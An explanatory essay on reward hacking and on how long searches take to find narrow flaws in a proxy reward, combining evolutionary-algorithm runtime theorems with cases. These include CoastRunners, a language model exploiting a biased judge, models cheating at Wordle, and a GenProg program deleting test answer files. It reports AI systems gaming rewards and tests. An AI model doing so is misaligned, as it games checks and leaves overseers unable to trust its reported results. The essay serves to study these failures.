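# How long search and optimisation take to find narrow flaws in a proxy reward

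## What it means for a flaw in a reward to be narrow

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score's designers wanted. It can arise wherever a machine searches for high scores. Evolutionary algorithms search by copying and mutating candidate solutions. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number (the reward) for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more.

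The standard example is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a computer game that most people understand as a race to the finish. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

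The game's score is the proxy reward, the number that the search maximises as a stand-in for what its designers want. The true reward measures what they do want, in this case a fast finish. The search usually has no access to it. A flaw is a region of behaviours with high proxy reward and low true reward, such as all the ways of circling in that lagoon. An exploit is one behaviour inside the region.

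The same split applies when a language model grades the answers of another model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write the judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. The bias term covers whatever the judge favours for its own sake, such as length or flattery. They define a model as hacking the reward when the expected bias term rises while the expected true reward stays level or falls.

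A policy is the probability distribution over actions or outputs that a model follows. For the boat it gives the chance of each move in each position; for a language model, the chance of each possible answer to a prompt. Training draws samples from the policy, scores them and adjusts the policy. One such scored sample, whether a single answer or a whole game, is a rollout. Trainers often add a penalty that grows as the policy π moves away from the original policy π₀, and they measure the movement by the KL divergence:

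KL(π, π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

If the original policy gave some answer with probability p and the new policy always gives that answer, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. For an answer the original gave half the time, this is 0.69 nats.

Recent estimates of how common reward hacking is vary widely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 attempt it in about 80% of tries at an early version of one task set, while the research group Transluce rated nearly 2% of real-world coding transcripts as severe cases of cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) counted it in 314 of 456 agent runs (69%). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates, because they depend on the task and on the software around the model.

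### Whether a strong search finds every flaw

Writers on AI safety disagree about what happens to small flaws as the search gets stronger. The essay *Goodhart's Curse*, whose title is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the pessimistic view, argues that a process that selects hard for a proxy will tend to select the places where the proxy overestimates the true value. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their worth scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions are each worth minus $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Picking the highest of the ten estimates gives a bad action about nine times in ten, even though each estimate is unbiased. A larger set of options makes the problem worse. A more powerful AI in effect searches a larger set, so on this view it would "find smaller loopholes".

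The example assumes an estimate for each of the ten actions, but a real search scores only a tiny fraction of the possible actions. The essay extends the argument to gradient methods, which improve a policy step by step without ever listing the options, but it also acknowledges that nobody has yet set out the exact conditions convincingly.

The researcher Richard Ngo was more hopeful in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast. He compared training with dog breeding. In some abstract sense, breeders' choices favour a dog that takes over the world, but breeding has never pushed dogs' motives in that direction. He thought "we might hope" for the same from AI systems, and that the extreme optima of the reward function would matter little. But he also criticised many machine-learning researchers for taking optimisation pressure too lightly.

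Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains how limited exploration can keep an agent from finding a reward. Convergence theorems guarantee that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms will reach the best possible policy. One of these, value iteration, estimates a value for every state of the world. A huge reward in a distant state raises the estimates of the states next to it, then of their neighbours, until the agent heads for the reward even from far away. Turner objects that no practical agent explores this thoroughly, since an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. His essay is about agents that seek the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by seizing the button that delivers it, and he does not claim that agents will miss ordinary loopholes. But his point about exploration applies to loopholes too, because training cannot reinforce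 a behaviour that never occurs.

The two camps are partly addressing different questions. The pessimists argue about which candidate wins once a search has scored it, while the replies are about which candidates a search ever scores. The remaining question is how long a search takes to find the flaw, and the answer depends on the way in which the flaw is small.

### Four senses of "narrow"

A narrow flaw is most often one with a low hit probability, the chance p that one sample from the current policy lands in the flaw. This probability depends on both the flaw and the policy. For example, Wang and colleagues biased a judge toward answers that praise themselves. Qwen3-4B, the small language model they were training, wrote such answers in 95% of trials when asked to. It had this ability from the start but seldom used it without being asked, and the habit took hold only around step 478 of training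 on a set of instruction-following tasks.

A flaw may instead be narrow because it has few neighbouring solutions. Nearly every small change to an exploit, such as altering one character or one move, then loses the reward, just as a password fails if one character is wrong. This matters most to a search with high locality, meaning one that tries only candidates close to those it already has.

In a neural network, "narrow" can have a third meaning, which is a small volume in the space of the network's weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network behaves, and a behaviour has a small volume if few settings of the weights produce it. Training moves through this space, and an output that is rare among samples need not be far away in it. A language model picks each word by giving every candidate a score and turning the scores into probabilities. If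 a word has a one-in-a-million chance of coming next, adding 13.8 to its score gives it an even chance.

Finally, a flaw can be narrow because the reward does not rise as a search approaches it. A search can climb towards a complete exploit if a partial one earns some of the extra reward, but if only the complete exploit earns any, the search has nothing to follow and must find it by luck. A peak's basin is the set of starting points from which a given method climbs to that peak, and it can be very large even when the peak is tiny.

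The lagoon flaw in CoastRunners is narrow by hit probability but wide by slope. A boat steering at random would hardly ever complete a circle in time with the three reappearing targets (OpenAI gives no estimate, but the manoeuvre is long and exact). The slope is wide because each target gives points separately. A boat earns some reward for hitting one target by chance and more for turning back to hit another, so training can build up the full circle in steps. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward (a reward given along the way to make a goal easier to learn) that changed the best policy from racing to circling.

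A hypothetical judge that adds a bonus to any answer containing one obscure word has a flaw of nearly the opposite shape. The hit probability might be one in a million, and half the word gets no bonus, so there is no gradient to follow. But the exploit has countless neighbours, because every other word in the answer can change without losing the bonus.

### How long blind sampling takes

The simplest search draws independent samples from a fixed policy and learns nothing from them. Its discovery time, the number of samples until the first exploit, depends on the hit probability alone. Each sample misses with probability 1 − p, and n samples in a row all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

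chance of at least one hit in n samples = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The mean waiting time T is the average number of samples the search takes to find the flaw. The first sample misses with probability 1 − p, and the search then still needs T more samples on average. Hence T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p.

The number of samples n needed for a chance c of at least one hit satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about ln(1/(1 − c)) / p. An even chance takes about 0.69/p samples, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. The mean wait is 1/p samples, which gives about a 63% chance of a hit. The mean is higher than the even-chance figure because a minority of very long waits pulls it up.

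| Hit probability p | Mean wait (samples) | Even chance of a hit | 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 500,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1,000 | 693 | about 3,000 | practically certain |
| One in a million | 1 million | 693,000 | about 3 million | 39% |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 693 million | about 3 billion | 0.05% |

The last column would fit a training run of 500 steps with 1,000 rollouts per step. In such a run, a one-in-a-thousand exploit turns up about once per step from the beginning, while a one-in-a-billion exploit turns up in only about one run in 2,000.

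The same two flaws differ much less in KL divergence. A policy that always produces the exploit is 6.9 nats from the original if p was one in a thousand, and 20.7 nats if p was one in a billion. The divergence is only three times larger, although the wait is a million times longer. A penalty on KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how long blind sampling will take, because the wait grows exponentially with the divergence.

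Most real searches are not blind, and their chance of hitting the flaw changes as they go. If pₜ is the chance of a hit at sample t, given no earlier hit, then the chance of missing the flaw in all n samples is the product of the terms 1 − pₜ, or roughly e raised to the power −(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ). Because the result depends on the sum of these probabilities, a late rise in pₜ can outweigh a long stretch in which a hit was very unlikely. Evolutionary algorithms sample near their best candidates, so they can need far fewer or far more samples than the 1/p that blind search needs on average, depending on whether increases in the proxy reward lead towards the flaw or away from it.

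Ordinary training can change p before the exploit has earned any reward. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the model learned to exploit the judge's bonus sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, and later when it tended to appear in bad ones. They attribute this to training for good answers, which also changes how often the feature appears. The evidence is a correlation across only six runs, but the explanation requires only the usual workings of reinforcement learning.

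### Existence, discovery, amplification and retention

For a search to end up exploiting a flaw, the flaw has to exist, and the search has to sample behaviour that exploits it, make that behaviour more common, and keep it. The waiting time for a first hit covers only the sampling stage. Much confusion about reward hacking comes from treating evidence about one stage as evidence about another.

A proxy reward is nearly guaranteed to have some flaw. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves a theorem about "unhackable" pairs of reward functions, in which no change of policy that raises the expected value of the proxy can lower that of the true reward. If all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a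 policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some change of policy always raises one and lowers the other. The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, where non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. It also does not cover how long a search would take to find the harmful change or how much harm that change would do.

A model can go through an entire training run without discovering a flaw in its reward. Wang and colleagues trained under eight combinations of task and planted bias, and in two of them the model never adopted the exploit, although the bonus was available. They suspect that the behaviours were too rare in those tasks and that longer training might have uncovered them.

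Amplification is an exploit's growth from occasional to regular use. Onset is the training step at which an exploit becomes common, by a threshold that each study sets. In five of the six runs where hacking occurred, the share of outputs with the exploit rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the run with a bonus for a rigid output format, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of trials even when explicitly asked. Wang and colleagues use onset to measure how easily a model discovers a bias, but it is a late measure because an exploit must occur and spread to some extent before it crosses any threshold. *SimHack* (2026) reports that onset depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the initial rate of hacking.

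Whether a search retains an exploit depends on the method. An elitist search, which never gives up its best candidate for a worse one, keeps an exploit for as long as the exploit scores best. Other searches can find an exploit and lose it again. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a test of retention within a single session, without training. Language models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, in a setting where they could access the hidden word. Two of the five models never cheated in this set-up. The other three often took several games to find the exploit, and after first using it they almost always used it again.

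An exploit can also persist by entering the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers with those words than to answers without them. The words became more frequent in rollouts, and trainers reused rollouts as examples for later fine-tuning, so the habit could reach the next model through the data as well as the reward. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never offered it, but mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

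## How long evolutionary algorithms take to find a hidden peak

How long an evolutionary algorithm takes to find a target depends on how the scores are arranged as well as on how rare the target is, whereas blind sampling depends only on rarity. Mathematicians have calculated this time exactly, or nearly so, for a few very simple algorithms on artificial problems. They measure it by the number of candidates the algorithm scores before it first produces one that is good enough, because scoring usually takes far longer than any other step (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017, *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*).

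The candidates are the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings when n is 100. In the standard problems, the target is the string of all ones. A different target would not change the results, because the algorithms treat zeros and ones alike. A "correct" bit is one that matches the target.

### Two simple searches on an easy slope

Randomised local search works as follows:

1. Start with a random string.
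2. Copy it and flip one bit of the copy at random.
3. Score the copy. If it scores at least as well as the old string, it replaces the old string. Otherwise, throw it away.
4. Return to step 2.

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm differs only in step 2, where it flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n. The ones in its name stand for one parent and one offspring, and the plus sign means that the next parent is chosen from the two. Both searches are elitist, meaning that they never accept a worse string.

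The evolutionary algorithm flips one bit per step on average. Lehre and Oliveto put the probability of exactly i flips in a step at about 1/(i! × e), where e is about 2.718. The algorithm flips one bit in about 37% of steps, two bits in about 18%, and none in another 37%. Very occasionally it flips many bits at once, so it can in principle reach any string from any other in one step. Local search changes only one bit at a time, so it gets stuck permanently once every single-bit change lowers the score.

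The easiest problem is OneMax, in which the score is the number of correct bits. When i bits are still wrong, local search picks one of them with probability i/n, so an improvement takes n/i steps on average. The evolutionary algorithm must also leave the other bits unchanged, which raises the average to about en/i steps. As i falls to zero, these waits add up to about n ln n steps for local search and en ln n for the evolutionary algorithm. With 100 bits, that is roughly 460 and 1,250 steps, whereas blind sampling would need about 10³⁰ samples.

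Multi-bit flips contribute almost nothing to this climb. Doerr (2021), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, takes this as a sign that large mutations are useful mainly for escaping local peaks.

### One needle on a flat plain

In the Needle problem, the target string scores 1 and every other string scores 0, so the scores don't show which strings are closer to the target. Until the search hits the target, each new string ties with the old one, so the search accepts every change and wanders at random.

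In 1999 Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer showed that the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes about 2ⁿ/(1 − 1/e) steps to find the needle. Doerr and Kelley (2023), in *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis*, later found the exact mean for any mutation rate r, the probability with which the algorithm flips each bit:

mean time = the sum, over j from 1 to n, of C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2r)ʲ).

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of n. These numbers add up to almost exactly 2ⁿ, and nearly all of the total comes from values of j close to n/2. For these values of j, at the usual rate of r = 1/n, the term (1 − 2r)ʲ is close to 1/e, which gives the 1999 result.

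For 100 bits, the mean is about 2.0 × 10³⁰ steps, compared with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for blind sampling. Mutation is slower because more than a third of its steps flip no bits and score the same string again. The remaining steps do no better than guesses, since a string one bit away from the needle scores the same as a string a hundred bits away. At a mutation rate of one half, each new string is independent of the last, and the formula gives 2ⁿ − 1, the same as blind sampling. Any lower rate makes every term in the sum larger, so the mean is higher.

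A few intermediate rewards make a hidden peak much faster to find. Doerr and Kelley also analysed a problem that divides the string into equal blocks and counts how many consecutive blocks, starting from the left, are all ones. With 100 bits in ten blocks of ten, the best string is still one string out of 2¹⁰⁰, but their formula for long strings gives a time of only about 200,000 steps. The search has to find ten all-ones blocks, each with a chance of about one in a thousand, but it can keep each one while it looks for the next.

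### A wider needle

The generalised Needle problem, which Carola Doerr and Martin Krejca introduced, gives the same reward to every string within k bits of the target. All other strings score 0, so the target is now wide but there is still no slope leading to it. Doerr and Kelley (2024), in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*, worked out the exact mean time for local search. When k is small compared with n, it is close to

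2ⁿ / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of strings exactly k bits from the target. These strings form the edge of the rewarded region, so a search that flips one bit at a time can enter only through them. The table gives results for 100 bits, and its last column comes from the exact formula.

| Radius k | Share of strings with the reward | Mean wait, blind sampling | Mean time, local search |
|---|---|---|---|
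| 0 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 40 | 2.8% | 35 | about 480 |

Widening the target from one string to a radius of ten bits cuts the time by a factor of more than ten trillion. But local search benefits no more from the width than blind sampling does, and at a radius of 40 it is about fourteen times slower than blind sampling. At that radius, a string needs 60 correct bits to earn the reward, and a random string has about 50. Blind sampling succeeds when it happens to draw a string with at least 60. Local search has to gain the missing bits one at a time, and the more correct bits it has, the more likely its next flip is to spoil one. Over a very long walk, local search would spend the same share of its time in the rewarded region as blind sampling does, but its visits come in clusters with longer waits between them.

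A longer string needs a wider peak for the same effect. Doerr and Kelley prove that the time stays exponential in n whenever k is below n/2 by a fixed fraction of n. With 100 bits and a radius of 40, one string in 35 receives the reward, compared with only about one in seven billion with 1,000 bits and a radius of 400.

At the other extreme, when k is within about √n of n/2, local search takes a number of steps proportional to n. Doerr and Krejca had suggested constant time when k is within a fixed distance of n/2. Doerr and Kelley point out that a random start has a fair chance of being √n bits short, and a search that changes one bit per step then needs at least √n steps.

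### A peak across a gap

In the Jump problem, the score rises with the number of correct bits until only k are wrong. It then drops for all strings with fewer than k wrong bits, except the target, which has the highest score. A search that follows the rising score therefore reaches strings with k wrong bits, where a gap of low-scoring strings separates it from the target.

Local search never crosses the gap, because every single-bit step towards the target lowers the score. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm can cross it only by flipping all k wrong bits, and no others, in one mutation. The chance of flipping those k bits is 1/nᵏ, and the chance of leaving the rest unchanged is about 1/e, so the wait is about e × nᵏ steps. Lehre and Oliveto prove that the mean time to cross lies between nᵏ and e × nᵏ. Climbing to the edge of the gap takes little time in comparison.

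| Gap k (n = 100) | Steps to cross, about e × nᵏ | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 4 | 270 million | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 2.7 trillion | 31 days |

The target in Jump is as rare as the needle, one string in 2¹⁰⁰. With a gap of four bits, the evolutionary algorithm finds it about 10²² times sooner than it finds the needle, because the slope leads the search close to it. Similarly, a flaw in a reward that random behaviour would practically never hit could be only a few changes away from good behaviour, and ordinary improvement would then bring the search close to it.

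This advantage disappears as the gap widens, and at 15 bits crossing it takes longer than blind sampling. In the worst case, the score falls with every step towards the target, so the search climbs to the string furthest from it and then has to flip every bit at once. Lehre and Oliveto note that such a "trap" takes on the order of nⁿ steps for a string of n bits. With 100 bits that is 10²⁰⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰ for blind sampling.

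### Thousands of small peaks on a slope

An elitist search can also get stuck on a small peak on the way to the target. A common defence is to let the search discard its best candidate, but Jorritsma, Lengler and Sudholt (2025) report in *Comma Selection Outperforms Plus Selection on OneMax with Randomly Planted Optima* that the theoretical support for this was thin. The usual method of discarding does not help at all on Jump. It does help on a related problem called Cliff, but they argue that both problems are untypical. After a search steps down from the edge of the cliff towards the target, most of its possible next steps lead back up, whereas random steps near a typical peak lead away from it.

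They therefore proposed a different test in which every string starts with its OneMax score, the number of correct bits. Each string independently receives a bonus of d points with a small probability p. The bonuses are fixed, so a string gets the same score every time it is evaluated. The result is a smooth slope with isolated peaks scattered at random.

The two algorithms compared on this landscape, (1+λ) and (1,λ), both make λ mutated copies of one parent in each generation, flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The (1+λ) algorithm is elitist, meaning that it replaces the parent only if the best offspring scores at least as well. The (1,λ) algorithm always replaces the parent with the best offspring, even if that offspring is worse. It can therefore stay on a peak only if at least one offspring is a clone (an exact copy) of the parent.

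With bonuses of equal size, the (1,λ) algorithm reaches a score close to n in time proportional to n ln n, much as it would without the bonuses. The (1+λ) algorithm takes about 1/p times longer because, once it is on a peak, it generally accepts only other strings with a bonus, and only a fraction p of the otherwise suitable strings have one. The strings with a bonus still form a slope, d points higher than the original, that the algorithm can climb slowly. It is therefore at most about n ln n times slower than the (1,λ) algorithm whenever the (1,λ) algorithm is efficient.

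Letting the sizes of the bonuses vary removes this limit. In *Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height*, Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling (2024) drew each bonus separately from a probability distribution. Their main condition is that a bonus one point larger must not be too much rarer. This holds for an exponential distribution, but not for one with a fixed maximum. If the bonuses follow an exponential distribution, the (1+λ) algorithm almost certainly needs at least exp(nᶜ) steps to get close to the target, for some constant c above zero, which grows faster than any power of n. The time also grows faster than any power of n if the bonuses follow a normal distribution. For a Pareto distribution, in which very large bonuses are much more common, they prove only that the time is at least a power of n. In all these cases the (1,λ) algorithm still takes time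 proportional to n ln n.

An example shows why the elitist algorithm does so badly. Suppose a string has 10,000 bits, of which 200 are wrong, and a bonus of d points, where d is several points. Suppose also that the chance of a bonus of at least x points falls as e⁻ˣ. About 2% of one-bit mutations correct a wrong bit, and the search accepts the new string if its bonus is at least d − 1. The other 98% spoil a correct bit, and the new string then needs a bonus of at least d + 1. A bonus that large is e², or about 7.4, times rarer, but mutations that spoil a bit are 49 times as common. The next string the search accepts is therefore between six and seven times as likely to be further from the target as closer to it.

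Each of these backward moves trades correct bits for a higher peak and makes the next escape harder. The bonus grows by at least a point, so suitable strings become at least 2.7 times rarer. Lengler and colleagues prove that, once the search is fairly close to the target, it almost always continues in this way until its bonus is very large. The main difficulty in the proof is that the bonuses are fixed in advance, so the strings already tried might provide information about those around the next peak. Lengler and colleagues resolve this by showing that the search has explored only a tiny part of a peak's surroundings when it first arrives there.

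The lower bound on the running time comes from the formula for blind sampling. The elitist algorithm must either spend a very long time far from the target or find a very large bonus before it gets close. Mutation cannot direct the search towards a large bonus because the bonuses are independent of one another, so finding one takes about as many samples as guessing would.

The (1,λ) algorithm escapes a peak because the peak's height does not affect how long the algorithm stays there. Each offspring is a clone of its parent with probability about 1/e, so a generation contains no clone with probability (1 − 1/e)^λ. With 12 offspring, this happens about once in 250 generations. If one string in 10,000 has a bonus, the algorithm finds a new peak only about once in 1,300 generations, and in between it climbs the ordinary slope.

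This works only with the right number of offspring. With too many, nearly every generation contains a clone and the algorithm behaves like the elitist one, while with too few, its score falls whenever improvements are rare. For 10,000 bits, a target score of 9,900 and bonuses on one string in 10,000, the theorem's conditions suggest about 10 to 20 offspring.

### Reading the planted peaks as flaws

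The papers on planted peaks do not discuss reward hacking, but one could interpret each peak as a narrow flaw in a proxy reward. The true reward would then be the number of correct bits, and the proxy would be the score including bonuses. Each flaw is a single string whose neighbours seldom have a bonus, and nothing in the score leads towards it.

On this interpretation, elitism makes little difference to discovery. If a fraction p of strings are flaws, any search that keeps producing new strings will evaluate a flaw about once every 1/p strings. The search misses the flaws only if it reaches its target first, which takes about n ln n samples, or roughly 92,000 for 10,000 bits. If flaws are much rarer than one string in 92,000, even the elitist algorithm will usually finish without evaluating one.

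Both algorithms find flaws, but the elitist algorithm keeps each one until it finds something with a higher proxy reward, which is usually a worse flaw. Its proxy reward therefore never falls, while its true reward tends to go down. The (1,λ) algorithm drops the flaws it finds and continues to improve.

However, the (1,λ) algorithm drops good narrow peaks as readily as bad ones. With as few offspring as the theorem requires, it cannot efficiently find a single best string. The target in the theorems is therefore slightly below the maximum score. A designer who wanted the exact optimum of a trustworthy score would do better with an elitist search.

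Elitism also makes the average time a misleading guide to the risk, because runs too rare ever to be observed can dominate it. Jorritsma and colleagues give an example with just one planted peak, a version of OneMax in which the string of all zeros scores n − 1 instead of 0. With 100 bits, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm has a chance of about one in 10³⁰ of starting on that string, and it will almost certainly never generate it otherwise. A typical run takes around a thousand steps. But a run that starts on the peak can leave only by flipping at least 99 bits at once, and that wait is long enough to raise the average over all runs to more than 10¹⁶⁰ steps.

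Some searches avoid getting stuck on a string with a lucky error in its score because they don't keep any single candidate. The compact genetic algorithm stores a probability for each bit, samples two strings using these probabilities, and then shifts the probabilities towards the better string. Lengler and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of this algorithm by Friedrich, Kötzing, Neumann and Radhakrishnan, which used a version of OneMax where every string has a fixed random error in its score. The algorithm almost certainly never sampled the same string twice before reaching a good solution, so a lucky error on one string could affect only one update. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm got stuck after a few steps on the same kind of problem.

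### What the theorems leave out

All of these results are about artificial problems, and none of the landscapes comes from a real reward. Lehre and Oliveto defend such problems as a way to develop methods of proof, which others have since applied to practical problems. But the planted peaks are independent of one another, whereas the flaws of a real reward often have a common cause. The boat in CoastRunners could circle its lagoon in many slightly different ways, all of which scored well because of the same rule about targets. A search that drops one such exploit still has others nearby, so the (1,λ) algorithm's escape may not carry over to real rewards.

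The planted-peak theorem is also very little help with strings of any particular length, so it can't be used to predict when a real search would become trapped. One part of its lower bound is exp(n^(ε/8)), where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.1, this is only about three steps for a string of a million bits. However, Lengler and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and the calculation with 200 wrong bits shows that the mechanism can operate on strings of moderate length.

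The most important thing these proofs leave out is knowledge of the problem. Their mutations flip bits without regard to meaning, which suits algorithms that Lehre and Oliveto recommend for problems people know very little about. A search that uses a language model to suggest changes to a program is very different, because the model has learned which changes tend to go together. In the Jump problem with 100 bits and a gap of six, blind mutation takes about 2.7 trillion steps to cross the gap. If another operator flipped exactly those six bits once in every thousand attempts, the search would cross in about a thousand steps, even with the scores unchanged.

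## Simulator and game bugs found by evolutionary search

From the 1990s onwards, researchers who evolved virtual robots, computer programs and game players kept finding flaws that nobody had planted, unlike the narrow peaks that mathematicians built into the running-time theorems. Most of these stories circulated only by word of mouth until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results.

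In evolutionary search, the proxy reward is called fitness, and fitter candidates leave more offspring. The anecdotes rarely include an exploit's ancestry, so we usually have to infer the path to it from how the score worked and how suddenly the exploit appeared.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks, and the small control networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he rewarded their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. His early attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

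The search probably reached tall, falling bodies through a series of small improvements. When a uniform tower of height h topples without slipping, its centre of mass moves about h/2 sideways. Over ten seconds, this gives an average speed of h/20, so a two-metre tower scores 0.1 metres per second and a four-metre tower scores 0.2. Sims's mutations changed block sizes by small amounts more often than by large ones, and each small increase in height raised the score slightly. The first improvements were also easy to find because nearly any tall body falls, whereas walking takes coordinated limbs.

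Sims typically used 300 creatures per generation, kept the best fifth and ran the search for 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations therefore tested roughly 24,000 new creatures, though the runs that produced the falling towers may have differed. He closed the loophole by letting each creature collapse before scoring began.

Peter Krcah later had similar trouble when he bred creatures to jump. He first rewarded the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also tall towers that scored well without moving. He then rewarded the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Scores rose nearly tenfold because some creatures now had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah's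 correction removed the towers, but evolution could still raise scores by making bodies taller, as it could under the first measure.

### Energy from errors in the physics

A physics simulator calculates motion in short time steps. Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which treats the velocity and the forces at the start of a step as if they held until its end. The error is tiny for slow motion but grows quickly for fast motion. If a part vibrates like an ideal spring, each step multiplies its energy by

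1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that vibrates once per second gains 0.4% per step, and one that vibrates ten times per second gains 39%.

Sims rewarded swimming speed, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The twitching produced spurious energy in the simulation, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Water resistance and joint limits make this case more complicated than a spring, but a faster twitch would still have produced more spurious energy, so a search could have improved the exploit gradually.

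Another bug affected creatures that Sims was breeding to jump. If a creature knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. A near miss presumably earned no reward, so evolution seems more likely to have found this exploit through a lucky mutation than through gradual improvement.

Nick Cheney and colleagues found a more roundabout exploit when evolving soft robots to move. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out again, which made the robots vibrate swiftly across the floor. Losing cells lengthened the steps gradually, but robots could sink into the ground only once the steps were long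 enough. The first losses may therefore not have raised the robots' scores, and may even have lowered them. Lehman and colleagues do not report the intermediate robots' scores.

### An overflow and a deletion

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes of a cable system that stops landing aircraft. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), each program set a new brake pressure for every ten metres of cable. The simulator added up penalties for stopping in the wrong place and for putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot, so a perfect program scored zero.

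Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately. These programs called for a braking force so large that the simulator's calculation overflowed. The result was too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

Search cannot reach this exploit by gradual improvement, because extra force raises the penalties until the number overflows. This leaves a gap like the one in the Jump problem, but a program can cross it in one step, for instance by multiplying two large quantities. Half of the settings in Feldt's published experiment also gave programs an exponential function, which turns a modest number into a huge one. Many random programs may therefore have triggered the overflow by accident. If each random program has a 0.3% chance of producing an exploit, the population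 of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing it before evolution begins.

The published experiment had 80 runs of 200 generations, with 1,000 programs in each generation. The best of the 80 resulting programs still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,300, so Feldt had presumably removed the loophole by then.

The clearest case of a flaw found in a single lucky step comes from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one set of experiments, researchers stored the correct answers in text files and rewarded programs for output close to those answers. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing.

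An evolved exploit normally becomes common because the candidates that have it leave more offspring. This one did not need to spread by inheritance, because a single program changed the scoring for all of its rivals. Nearly all of the wait was therefore for the first program to find the exploit.

### The Qbert bug

In the arcade game Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play this and seven other Atari games. They used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s, which they call canonical to distinguish it from newer versions. Their network had about 1.7 million weights, and each generation went as follows:

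1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add random noise to the weights of each copy.
2. Play one game with each copy and rank the copies by score.
3. Take the noise that produced the best 50 copies, average it with more emphasis on the higher ranks, and add the result to the current network.

The strategy never keeps an old network just because it scored well, and it never adopts a single offspring outright. Under the rank formula, the best offspring supplies only about 8% of the average, regardless of its winning margin.

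One trained network completed the first level of Qbert and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game failed to advance to the next level. The platforms began to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching nearly a million by the time limit of 25,000 moves. It would presumably have gone higher with a longer limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. Lehman and colleagues report that the bug depends on completing the first level in a specific sequence, and that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about it.

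Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks per game with their own method and three with their re-implementation of OpenAI's newer evolution strategy, which estimates a gradient from the scores of all the copies. They then tested each Qbert network on 30 games. The table lists the average scores from best to worst at each stage.

| Method | After at most 800 processor-hours | After 4,000 processor-hours |
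|---|---|---|
| Canonical evolution strategy | 8,000; 6,625; 5,850 | 263,242; 16,673; 5,137 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 8,275; 1,400; 1,250 | 12,775; 5,075; 4,300 |

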